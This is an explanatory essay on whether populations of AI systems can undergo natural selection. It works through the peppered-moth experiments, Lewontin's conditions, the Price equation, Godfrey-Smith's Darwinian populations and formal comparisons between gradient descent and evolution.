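# Evolutionary selection in populations of AI systems: what it requires and whether neural networks can undergo it

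## What natural selection is and how a neural network is made

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because members with some heritable traits reproduce more than members without them. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed it in 1858, and it explains how living things can come to fit their surroundings without a designer. An artificial neural network is software whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Nearly all the AI systems that now write, translate or produce computer code are neural networks. Engineers find the numbers with a training procedure that repeatedly makes small corrections, rather than writing them by hand. This gradual improvement looks enough like evolution that people often say AI systems evolve, or that companies breed them. Whether this is literally true depends on how both processes work.

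### Selection in a population of moths

The peppered moth in British woods has a pale, speckled form and a dark form, and a single gene accounts for the difference. During the industrial revolution, pollution killed the lichen on trees and soot darkened the bark, and dark moths became common. They have become rare again since about 1970, as the air has become cleaner. The usual explanation is that birds eat more of the moths that stand out against the bark.

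By the 1990s a number of biologists doubted this, partly because earlier experimenters had pinned dead moths to tree trunks or released live ones at unnaturally high densities. Michael Majerus, a British geneticist, spent six years on a better test but died before publishing the results, which Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). Majerus had released 4,864 moths in a garden near Cambridge, a few each night, on the kinds of branches where he had found wild moths resting, and noted which ones were missing four hours after sunrise. By then, 963 of the 4,522 pale moths (21 per cent) and 100 of the 342 dark moths (29 per cent) had gone. Allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was about 91 per cent of a pale moth's, with a range of uncertainty from 84 to 97 per cent.

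That handicap is modest, but a moth lives for several days and every generation faces it again. Cook and colleagues inferred a disadvantage of roughly 10 to 20 per cent per generation from the long decline of the dark form. At 15 per cent, the ratio of dark to pale moths would fall to about a fifth of its starting value in ten generations.

Majerus saw birds take only about a quarter of the moths that vanished, so some of the others might have flown off. Critics had also suggested that dark and pale moths differ in physiology or migrate differently. Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, avoided both problems by using paper moths with pastry bodies, which cannot fly away or differ in physiology. On lichen-covered trees, 64 per cent of the pale models survived 48 hours, compared with 43 per cent of the dark ones. Together, the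 two experiments make it hard to doubt that colour itself causes the difference in survival.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains, Darwin argued that every population, even of elephants, would keep growing if it were not checked by predators, disease, and limited food and nesting sites. Because of these checks, only some members reproduce. If members differ in ways that affect their chances of reproducing, and offspring resemble their parents, the helpful traits spread. Repeated often enough, this process can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye. The biologist Richard Lewontin later condensed Darwin's argument into three conditions.

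Biologists define an individual's fitness as the expected number of offspring or copies that it leaves, so a dark moth that happens to escape every bird and lays hundreds of eggs still has lower fitness than the pale moth beside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the biologist C. H. Waddington, for whom the fittest are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (gametes are eggs and sperm). An old worry is that if this is all fitness means, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition and explains nothing. Predicting survival from an individual's traits avoids this problem. Walton and Stevens measured how closely each form of the moth matches lichen to a bird's eye, predicted from this which form would survive better, and then put the models on the trees.

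### Evolution, drift and breeding

Evolution is a broader term than selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* gives its traditional definition as any change in a population's genetic composition, though the definition has critics. Selection is one cause of such change, but it can also keep a population as it is. Darwin studied plants that persist in two forms with differently built flowers, and he argued that selection maintains both forms because the arrangement helps plants fertilise each other.

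Drift is change that comes from chance differences in reproduction. If a falling branch kills five of the six dark moths in a small wood, the dark form becomes rarer, but not because of its colour. *7 Things You Should Believe About Drift and Selection* (Millstein, 2007) defines selection as a process in which heritable differences between individuals are causally relevant to their reproductive success, and drift as one in which they are not. Philosophers and biologists still disagree about exactly what drift is, but on Millstein's definition, telling it apart from selection requires finding out why a form became common as well as counting how many individuals have it.

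In breeding, unlike in natural selection, people set the criterion and control the mating. A pigeon fancier decides which birds will mate, and over the years the flock comes to suit the fancier's taste. Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction work as they do in the wild, which is why Darwin could use breeders as his model for nature. But the resulting traits may be useless or harmful to a bird living on its own. The present dispute over whether AI systems are being bred or are evolving by themselves is largely about whether people control the selection.

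### From random numbers to a running model

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights are adjustable and determine how the network responds to any input. A large language model has billions of them. Engineers choose the layout of the units and usually start with random weights, so the output is noise at first.

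Next they need an error measure, a formula that turns the network's performance into a single number, where lower is better. A language model's first task is to predict the next piece of a text, and the error is high when the model gives a low probability to the piece that comes next.

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the error down. For every weight, the computer calculates how steeply the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

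new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

A network with one weight can illustrate gradient descent. Suppose it multiplies its input by the weight *w*, the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the error is the square of the difference between the output and the right answer. At *w* = 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the error is 16. The slope of the error there is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises *w* by 0.8, to 1.8. The output is then 3.6 and the error is 5.76. A second step raises *w* to 2.28 and lowers the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the error is zero.

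A real training run does this to all the weights at once, measures the error on a fresh batch of examples each time, and goes on for many thousands of steps. Each step overwrites the previous weights. Engineers save copies along the way, mainly so they can go back if something breaks.

The first long training run produces a base model. Developers then usually fine-tune it, which means they continue training its existing weights on a smaller and more specific body of material, such as sample conversations, medical records or ratings of the model's own answers. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than starting again from random numbers, and if the developer has published the base model, other people can do it too. One base model can therefore have many descendants, which form lineages, or chains of ancestors and descendants.

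At release, the developer stops adjusting the weights and stores them in one or more files. Some companies keep the files on their own servers and sell access, and others let anyone download them. To answer a user, a computer loads the weights into memory and runs the model. Each running copy is called an instance, and a popular model may have thousands of instances running at once, all with identical weights. Their answers can still differ because each instance has received different text and the software normally picks words with some randomness. A conversation ordinarily doesn't change the weights. To change the model itself, the developer has to train it again and release new files.

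### Where copying happens and where change happens

When a moth reproduces, its cells copy their DNA with occasional mistakes, called mutations, and mating mixes the genes of two parents. Reproduction therefore copies genes and introduces variation at the same time, so every egg differs slightly from its parents, whether or not the differences are useful.

In neural networks, copying and variation mostly happen separately. Copying a file of weights is exact, so a model can usually spread across the world without varying. The weights change during training, when the model is not being copied. The separation is not complete, because people sometimes shrink a model by rounding off its weights, and the smaller copy behaves a little differently from the original.

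So copying a network repeatedly does not add variation, whereas bacteria accumulate differences as they multiply in a dish. A person or a program has to introduce the differences. Every later copy also inherits everything that training has put into the weights, whereas a moth that has learned to avoid a certain bird cannot pass that knowledge on through its eggs. This kind of inheritance is called Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on what they acquire in life.

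### The comparison before modern AI

Samuel Butler, an English writer who had emigrated to New Zealand, got hold of Darwin's book soon after it appeared. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, traces how this led to a dialogue for and against Darwin in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, and then to a letter signed Cellarius on 13 June 1863. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler treated watches as the small descendants of bulky medieval clocks and proposed that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. This is breeding, in the terms above. Butler also saw that machines lacked the means to reproduce. He first wrote that the birth of new machines would always remain in human hands, but later allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs because people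 would find it in their interest to supply them. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, though it is hard to tell from his tone how serious he was.

The mathematician Alan Turing listed Butler's later chapters on machines, from the novel *Erewhon*, in the bibliography of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In that paper, Turing (1950) suggested programming something like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. An experimenter was unlikely to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so they would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because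 an intelligent experimenter can judge merit without waiting for survival to reveal it, and can probably think of a change that would fix a weakness once they have found its cause. Later writers call such deliberate changes directed variation, as opposed to random mutation.

Turing's scheme has two levels: evolution across successive designs for a child machine, and education within a single machine, which Turing did not call evolution. Gradient descent is much closer to education.

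Forty years later, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, forecast human-designed organisms whose reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control and which would therefore evolve extremely fast. Their nearest example was the computer virus. It copies itself without help, but a random change in its code almost always breaks it, so viruses improved chiefly because programmers rewrote them. Farmer and Belin expected people to keep doing the rewriting at first, for commercial ends, much as car makers revise their blueprints. They thought control of the "genome" could later pass to the artificial organisms themselves, as if a giraffe saw the advantage of a longer neck and engineered its offspring to have one.

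Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, put that forecast into mathematical form. They model a population that has to adapt after its environment changes. If individuals keep the behaviour they inherited and only selection operates, adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the right behaviour starts out rare. If individuals can learn and pass on what they learned, the population no longer has to wait for the few with the right behaviour to multiply. If the learning is effective enough, the population adapts fastest when individuals also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. But when the standard for "best" is wrong, extra search only brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. Lo and Zhao proved these theorems for an idealised population and did not measure any actual AI system, but the theorems support the intuition about speed that Turing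 shared with Farmer and Belin.

### One thing that changes, many things that do not

All of these writers had many machines in mind: Butler's clocks and watches, Turing's series of child machines, Farmer and Belin's self-copying organisms. A training run has only one network. The network at step 1,000 is the network at step 999 with its weights slightly changed. It did not reproduce more than a competing network, and no variants of it failed along the way. Training improves the network by small steps, as a potter does when pressing clay into a bowl, but neither process is natural selection.

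After a network is released there are many copies of it, perhaps an enormous number, but they all have the same weights. Whether one instance runs for a minute or a year makes no difference to the next one that starts. Selection requires a population whose members differ in something they can pass on. Training involves plenty of change but apparently no population, and the running copies, though something like a population, have no heritable differences.

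## The exact conditions for natural selection

Biologists and philosophers usually start from the three conditions that Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, drew out of Darwin's argument:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more (heritability of fitness).

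While these conditions hold, Lewontin wrote, the population will evolve.

This recipe requires a correlation between parents and offspring but no particular mechanism of inheritance, so habits that children learn from their parents could satisfy it as well as genes do. It also does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the population.

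The individuals need not be alive. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of its building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme sometimes made mistakes, producing mutant molecules. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original RNA every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original RNA would grow about 40,000-fold in an hour if the ingredients lasted. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The RNA relied on the enzyme to copy it, which is called scaffolded reproduction. Viruses also reproduce this way.

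### Inheritance and time

Lewontin's third condition, that fitness is heritable, is slightly wrong, and he changed it in later versions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and their offspring are also tall, but height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation. The population has become taller although fitness was not heritable, so it is enough for the trait itself to be heritable.

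The resemblance can also be weak. Offspring only have to be more like their own parents than like randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. New variants don't have to arise at random either. Selection can act on directed variation, although it then explains less of the result.

Counting offspring can mislead if the count ignores time. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of cell that reproduce by splitting in two. Type A splits every day and type B every two days. Each cell has two offspring, so a simple count shows no difference in fitness, but after ten days one A cell has become 1,024 cells and one B cell has become 32. Fitness therefore has to mean the expected number of descendants over some fixed period.

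### The Price equation

A more exact account of evolutionary change comes from an equation that George Price published in 1970. It compares a population with its descendants:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

- z is the value of a trait, such as height, in one member of the original population, and z̄ is the average over all members.
- Δz̄ is the difference between the average among the descendants and the original average.
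- w is the number of descendants that a member leaves, and w̄ is the average of this number.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z: the average of w × z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants.
- Δz is the difference between the average trait value of a member's descendants and that member's own value.
- E(wΔz) is the average of w × Δz over all members, so changes in large families count for more.

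The equation follows from these definitions. If z′ is the average trait value of a member's descendants, the average over all descendants is E(wz′)/w̄, because each member counts once for every descendant. Multiplying by w̄ and replacing z′ with z + Δz gives E(wz) + E(wΔz). Subtracting w̄z̄ turns E(wz) into Cov(w, z), so w̄ times the change in the average trait value equals Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

In a simple example, four variants have trait values (z) of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and leave 1, 1, 3 and 3 descendants (w). The average trait value is 0.5 and the average number of descendants is 2. The average of w × z is (0 + 0 + 3 + 3)/4 = 1.5, so the covariance between w and z is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The average trait value among the descendants depends on inheritance. In all three cases below, the 0s have only 0s as descendants.

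| Average among descendants of the 1s | Cov(w, z) | E(wΔz) | Δz̄ | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect inheritance) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.175 | 0.675 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last case, the 1s have six descendants, and an average of 2/3 could mean that four are 1s and two are 0s. Adding the two descendants of the original 0s makes four of each kind, the same proportions as before. The members vary, the 1s leave three times as many descendants as the 0s, and 1s are much more likely than 0s to have descendants that are 1s. Fitness is heritable too, because if nothing else changes, the descendants of 1s will leave 7/3 descendants on average and the descendants of 0s only 1. So the proportions stay the same even though all three of Lewontin's conditions hold, in both the earlier and the later version.

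Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, gives a similar example with two large and two small individuals, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Both examples depend on biased inheritance, which lowers the trait as much as selection raises it. The bias can be confined to one individual, as in another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, which has three short and three tall parents. Five of them each have one child of their own height. The sixth, who is tall, has four tall children and three short ones. Tall parents have more children on average, and their children are taller on average, but the next generation is again half tall and half short because the parent with the most children passes on height least reliably.

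Selection still affects the average in these populations. If all four variants in the worked example had left the same number of descendants, with inheritance as in the last row, the average would have fallen to 1/3. The size of the effect attributed to selection depends on how the total change is divided. In the version of the Price equation above, selection raises the average by 0.25 and inheritance lowers it by 0.25. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, prefers a version that uses the covariance between w and z′, the trait value of the descendants. In that version, selection raises the average by 1/6 and inheritance lowers it by 1/6, which matches the fall to 1/3 without selection.

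Okasha concluded that this second covariance is the fundamental condition for evolution by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith replied with a case in which all parents are equally tall, but those with the most children happen to have taller children. Okasha's covariance is positive, yet height cannot explain why some parents had more children, because the parents did not differ in height. This seems a good reason to keep the parents' trait in the definition, whichever version of the equation is more convenient.

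### Causes and accidents

The Price equation is true by definition, so it holds whatever made some members reproduce more. A falling branch that kills mostly dark moths produces a covariance between colour and reproduction, just as predation by birds does. A trait can also spread because it accompanies a useful one. If dark moths were resistant to some disease, an epidemic of it would make the dark form more common even if darkness itself gave moths no benefit.

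Godfrey-Smith separates selection from accident much as Millstein does, by requiring that differences in the trait be partly responsible for the differences in reproduction. This was easy to check with the paper moths, since they differed only in colour. He objects to comparing individuals' actual number of offspring with the expected number, because an individual can have the expected number by luck.

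Godfrey-Smith gives both a definition of evolution by natural selection and a recipe for it. He defines it as change in a population due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. This definition covers every real case but does not predict when change will happen. The recipe does predict change, but it simplifies. It assumes that generations do not overlap, and it requires that the trait varies, that it covaries with the number of offspring partly because of its own effects, and that offspring inherit it without a bias in either direction. The case in the last row of the table does not meet the recipe's requirement of unbiased inheritance.

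### Minimal and paradigm Darwinian populations

After about 1970, selection made dark moths rarer, but it only changed the proportions of two existing forms. Populations that can evolve an eye must have something more, and Godfrey-Smith tried to work out what it is in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He defines a Darwinian population as a collection of particular things that has the capacity to evolve by natural selection. A minimal one has only the three basic ingredients, while a paradigm one also scores highly on several further scales and can produce new and complex structures. Many populations lie between the two.

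Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) reviewed the book in a symposium with the same title, and Daniel Dennett considered these scales its most valuable contribution. One of them requires the idea of a fitness landscape, an imaginary map on which each possible design is a location and its fitness is the height of the ground. There are five main parameters:

| Parameter | What it measures | What happens when it is low |
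|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | How reliably offspring resemble their parents | Copying errors destroy useful traits faster than selection can accumulate them |
| Abundance of variation (V) | How much the members differ | There is little for selection to act on |
| Competition over reproduction (α) | How far one member's reproduction reduces that of others | Less fit members can go on multiplying alongside fitter ones |
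| Smoothness of the fitness landscape (C) | Whether similar designs have similar fitness | The population gets stuck on poor designs because no small change is an improvement |
| Dependence on intrinsic character (S) | How far differences in reproduction come from the members' own features | Change is mostly drift |

The role of competition is less clear. Lewontin's bacteria show that selection can happen without it. When settlers brought rabbits to Australia, the rabbits eventually multiplied so fast that many of the less fit ones did well too. One variant's success means fewer of another only when food or space runs short. Matthewson (2015) argues in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* that competition over reproduction is one of the core attributes of paradigm populations.

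The cells of a human body are an example of a marginal population. They mutate, pass their mutations on when they divide, and differ in how often they divide. But an egg or sperm cell can have descendants in the next human generation, and a skin cell cannot, mainly because of where each is in the body. The body also suppresses most of the competition that the single-celled ancestors of these cells faced. Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of shift de-Darwinizing, and cancer partly undoes it.

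These distinctions matter for predictions about AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases its argument on variation, retention and differential fitness, which resemble Lewontin's conditions. Showing that AI systems satisfy all of these conditions would not establish how close they come to a paradigm population.

### Why complex traits need more than the minimum

Complex traits need many rounds of selection, each starting from the results of the last. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, calculates how much difference this makes, using an example that Richard Dawkins made famous. A combination lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each and opens only at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who spins every wheel at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years on average to open it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the average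 time falls to about 10 minutes when the letters must come right in order from left to right, and to about a minute and a half, by Arthur's formula, when they can come right in any order.

A bigger population helps the first method only a little. One person making a billion random guesses can expect to find a target of about 6 letters. A billion people making a billion guesses each can expect to find one of only about 12, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with length.

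Arthur derives three conditions for what he calls cumulative selection. The features of a system must vary randomly over time; different states of the system must last for different lengths of time; and each state must be about as persistent as the ones just before it, a condition he calls memory. Memory fails if wheels that already show the right letter slip too often. Beyond a certain rate of slipping, the search becomes no better than random guessing. This error threshold is why the fidelity of heredity must be high, not just above zero.

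The lock is a favourable case because every correct letter is an improvement, whatever the other wheels show. Arthur uses a word puzzle to show what can go wrong. Changing HEAD into TAIL takes four single-letter changes if the intermediate strings can be any letters. If they must all be English words, one route takes five (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL). For other pairs of words there may be no route. In evolution, a valid word corresponds to a viable organism, and whether there is a route that selection can follow depends on how smooth the fitness landscape is.

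A filter does not accumulate changes. Arthur describes a stack of sieves with finer and finer meshes. Only the smallest beads reach the bottom. They were in the mixture from the start, although it looks as if the sieves have improved them step by step. Around 1900 the botanist Hugo de Vries argued that natural selection is only a sieve, since a change must exist before selection can favour it.

*Evolution and Natural Selection* answers de Vries by pointing out that although selection doesn't produce a mutation, it also multiplies the animals in which that mutation could complete a trait such as an eye. Suppose an animal has every gene it needs for an eye except one, and the missing mutation occurs in one birth in a million. If 100 animals with this background are born in each generation, the mutation will take about 10,000 generations to appear. If selection has raised those births to a million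 per generation, it will take about one generation.

Cumulative adaptation therefore needs a continuing supply of variation, inheritance reliable enough to preserve gains, and a series of improvements that can each arise from the one before. Arthur's lock shows that a single changing object can meet these needs in principle. But the lock preserves its gains because of a stipulated rule that correct letters stay put. In a biological population, reproduction preserves gains and also multiplies the number of individuals in which the next improvement can arise. A single object that improves cumulatively needs some other mechanism to preserve its gains.

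### Reproduction or persistence

Whether selection requires reproduction is disputed. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills more individuals of type B than of type A while none reproduce. Type A becomes more common. Textbooks often treat a change in gene frequencies as enough for evolution, and by that standard this looks like evolution by natural selection.

The textbook definitions can be read as requiring a change from one generation to the next, in which case selection has not occurred until the survivors reproduce. This requirement is imprecise for most species, including humans, because generations overlap and it is unclear how many of the survivors would have to reproduce first. Godfrey-Smith excludes differences in survival alone from his definition, but presents this as a decision about where to draw a line through a grey area.

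The Price equation does not settle whether natural selection requires reproduction, because it can link ancestors to descendants through survival as well as reproduction. A member that survives counts as its own single descendant. If one of the two 0s in the worked example dies and the other three members survive without reproducing, the average rises from 0.5 to 2/3.

Shanahan argues in *Evolution, Phenotypic Selection, and the Units of Selection* that, contrary to the usual view, a unit of selection need not be defined by heritability. Selection could then act on things that pass nothing on, and evolution would be a separate, later matter.

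The main argument for selection by persistence is that some things appear to become well adapted without reproducing in any ordinary sense. One is Pando, an aspen grove whose trunks grow from a shared root system. Others are whole ecosystems and even the Earth with all its life, which some scientists call Gaia. Frédéric Bouchard and Ford Doolittle, among others, have proposed that selection depends on how long a pattern lasts, and that reproduction is only one way to make it last. Dennett also complained that Godfrey-Smith paid too little attention to the gradient between differential replication and differential persistence.

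Critics have two main objections to these proposals. Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected to the idea that Gaia evolves because there is only one Gaia and it has no daughter planets. The other objection is that the less exotic cases don't require a new theory. According to Arthur, François Papale argues that Pando's trunks are a population that reproduces asexually, much as bacteria do. Arthur agrees that Pando alone is no reason to abandon the standard account.

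Arthur compromises by keeping the name natural selection for populations that reproduce and treating it as one kind of cumulative selection. This lets him include cases that fail Lewontin's test, such as a model in which newborn animals pick up their gut microbes at random from a common pool. The young do not resemble their parents in how many microbes they carry, so the trait is not heritable. But the population's average carries over from one generation to the next, and hosts with more microbes have more offspring, so the average can still rise.

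Simple survival is much weaker than either process. A shrinking collection of things that never change or reproduce is one of Arthur's sieves, in which the sturdiest remain and nothing new appears. Lewontin made a similar distinction about the origin of life. Molecules that form independently of one another have no heredity, so natural selection cannot act on them. It could begin with droplets that grew and divided, some faster than others, while less stable ones broke down. Persistence can lead to complex adaptation only if the persisting thing keeps changing and retains its improvements.

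*Evolution and Natural Selection* sorts cases by how successful variants are retained. In biological evolution, the variants themselves reproduce. In trial-and-error learning, the brain registers that an action succeeded and makes it more likely next time, but the action itself does not reproduce. Both processes involve variation and selective retention, but only the first is natural selection in the usual sense. Much of the argument about neural networks comes from treating the two processes as the same.

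### Tests for a claimed case of natural selection

Someone who claims that a set of AI systems is undergoing natural selection has to be able to answer the following questions.

1. **Population.** What are the members, and what counts as one of them reproducing?
2. **Variation.** Do the members differ, and do new differences keep arising?
3. **Reproduction.** Do some members leave more descendants than others over the same period?
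4. **Heredity.** Do descendants resemble their own ancestors more than they resemble the rest of the earlier population, and is there a bias in what they inherit?
5. **Cause.** Does the trait in question help to produce the differences in reproduction, or does it spread by accident or alongside something else?
6. **Competition.** Does the success of one member come at the expense of others?
7. **Accumulation.** Is copying reliable enough to preserve improvements, and can small changes lead from one improvement to the next?

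A process in which nothing reproduces fails the third test, but it may still be selection by persistence, or cumulative selection in Arthur's sense. A process that passes the first five tests is natural selection, though perhaps a minimal kind that only changes the proportions of existing variants. Whether it can also build complex traits that no one designed depends partly on the last two tests and on a steady supply of new variation.

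## Whether training a single network is a form of selection

The equations for natural selection and gradient descent are very similar, and some researchers treat the two as versions of one process. However, a training run begins and ends with one network, so it appears not to meet the requirements for natural selection. Training by reward is harder to classify, because the network produces many different answers and the more successful kinds become more common.

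### The argument from shared mathematics

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes the most general case. He starts from the Price equation and takes the part of the change that comes from differences in reproduction, which is the covariance between fitness and the trait. On a graph of fitness against the trait, with one point for each member of the population, one line fits the points best. The covariance equals the slope of that line times the variance of the trait, a measure of how widely the members are spread around their average. If fitness is scaled so that its average is 1, then:

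change in average trait = variance × slope

Biologists call the version for many traits the Lande equation. Gradient descent has the same form if the slope is that of performance, which rises as the error falls:

change in weight = step size × slope

Frank extends this to a general formula, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

- θ is the average trait of a population, or the weights of a single network.
- f is the slope of fitness or performance.
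- M determines how far a given slope moves θ. In natural selection it is the variance, and in gradient descent it is the step size.
- b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps' movement over into the next one.
- ξ is random noise.

Natural selection, gradient descent and Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, all fit the formula with different choices for these terms, so Frank regards them as special cases of the same process. He also argues that the formula doesn't need a population, because once M, f and the other terms are known, further details about how many individuals have which traits don't affect how the average changes.

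### One step of each process

Suppose a trait x follows a bell curve in a large population, with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1. An individual's fitness is exp(−x²/2), which is highest at x = 0, so an individual at 1 leaves about 61 per cent as many offspring as one at 0. If offspring are identical to their parents, one round of selection divides the average by 1 plus the variance, so it falls from 1 to 1/1.1, or about 0.909.

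Suppose a network has a single weight x, also starting at 1, and its error is x²/2, which is lowest where fitness was highest. The slope of the error at 1 is 1, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.9.

The results are close because the variance and the step size are both 0.1. They differ slightly because the population is spread out, and the slope of the best-fitting line is 0.909 in size instead of 1.

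Bayes' rule for updating beliefs gives the same number. Someone who estimates a quantity at 1, with a variance of 0.1, and then gets a reading of 0 from an instrument whose errors have a variance of 1 should revise the estimate to 0.909. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* describes the algebraic equivalence between this rule and a standard model of selection as already known. A shared formula lets researchers apply results from one field to another, but it doesn't make a process natural selection. Revising an estimate, for example, involves no reproduction.

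### What happens without variation

Selection and gradient descent give different results if every member of the population has x = 1. All members then have the same expected number of offspring, so the average stays at 1 until a mutation occurs. Gradient descent uses only one value of x at a time, so it still moves from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81, and on towards zero.

Even a population that starts with variation gradually uses it up:

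| Rounds | Population average, without mutation | Population variance | Single weight under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.00003 |

Frank notes that strong selection does this in nature too, and that mutation may take a while to restore the lost variance. If mutation brought the variance back to 0.1 after every round, the population average would be 0.386 after ten rounds, not far behind gradient descent.

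Selection requires a population of individuals that actually differ. An individual at 0.9 leaves more offspring than one at 1.1, so the average shifts without anyone calculating the slope. Gradient descent does calculate the slope, by working out how the error would change if the weight were slightly different, and never has to make the slightly different network.

With many traits, the contrast is greater. Even if longer legs would greatly help an animal, selection can't lengthen them when all members of the species have legs of the same length. Gradient descent can adjust every weight in the network at every step. Frank makes the same point about his formula, noting that a lack of variation in some direction prevents the gain that would otherwise follow from the slope, whereas an algorithm's designer can choose M. He describes the slope-driven part of gradient descent as a single-value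 update "lacking a population".

His derivation gets from a population to a single network by letting the variance shrink towards zero. In that limit, selection alone stops changing the average. With a variance of 0.001, for example, one round would move the average only from 1 to 0.999. Gradient descent keeps moving because a step size chosen by an engineer replaces the variance, so the mathematics no longer includes a population.

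Applying the Price equation to a training run gives the same answer. The network before a step is the only ancestor, and the network after it is the only descendant. With one ancestor, the number of descendants cannot vary, so the covariance term is zero. The other term, which measures how descendants differ from their ancestors, accounts for the whole change. Frank presents his law as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis, and it is best read as a result about mathematical form.

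### Whether successive versions make up a population

Frank sees something like a population in ordinary training. Each step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the calculated slope is partly random. This noise hardly matters where the true slope is steep, but it dominates where the slope is nearly flat, and there the weights wander. Over a long enough time, the positions they visit resemble a population scattered over the same region. The Adam optimizer also uses the history of earlier steps, which Frank treats as a substitute for information from many individuals at once.

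The successive positions that one network passes through during training differ from a population of networks in two ways. Each position has exactly one successor, however well the network performs there, and the positions don't compete, because they never exist at the same time. The network does stay longer in some regions than in others. This difference in persistence may be enough for selection in the broad sense used by those who count persistence, but it isn't a difference in reproduction.

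The variety within a batch doesn't make training a form of selection either, because the computer calculates the gradients for all the examples using the same set of weights.

### Mutation without a population

Gradient descent might still count as selection if it were equivalent to a process that already counts. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a result of this kind. Neuroevolution means improving networks by random mutation and testing, with no calculation of slopes. They studied a very simple version:

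1. Measure the network's error.
2. Mutate the network by adding a small random number to every weight. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ.
3. Keep the mutated network if its error is no higher than before. If the error has risen by an amount ΔU, keep it with probability exp(−βΔU), and otherwise return to the old weights.
4. Repeat from the first step.

The number β sets how strict the test is. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, as the mutations become very small, the average over many runs follows gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. Each run follows the same path with random noise added.

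An example with a single weight shows why. Suppose x = 1 and the error is again x²/2, each mutation is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, and β is 10. A downward mutation always survives the test. An upward one raises the error by about 0.01, so it survives about 90 per cent of the time. The slope affects the average movement through the upward mutations that fail. That average is half of −0.01 plus half of 0.9 × 0.01, or −0.0005 per attempt. The formula gives a step size of 10 × 0.01²/2 = 0.0005, and since the slope is 1, gradient descent also moves the weight by −0.0005.

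If β is infinite, the test rejects every mutation that raises the error. The average movement is still in the direction of gradient descent, but its length is about 0.4σ no matter how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. With the strictest test and a network of 7,489 adjustable numbers, the average of 100 mutation runs was essentially the network that gradient descent produced. In another experiment, with a finite β, the average of 1,000 runs resembled gradient descent, although single runs looked little like it. The match was worse with larger mutations.

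The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every weight mutates independently, by random amounts drawn from the same bell curve.
- The mutations are very small. For finite β, they must also change the error so little that βΔU is small.
- The rule for keeping a mutation is the one described above.
- The error depends only on the weights, so testing the same network twice gives the same result.

Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, in which networks in a population communicate or mutations alter the layout of the units, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. The last assumption also does not hold in much of nature, where an animal's success depends on luck and on what its rivals do.

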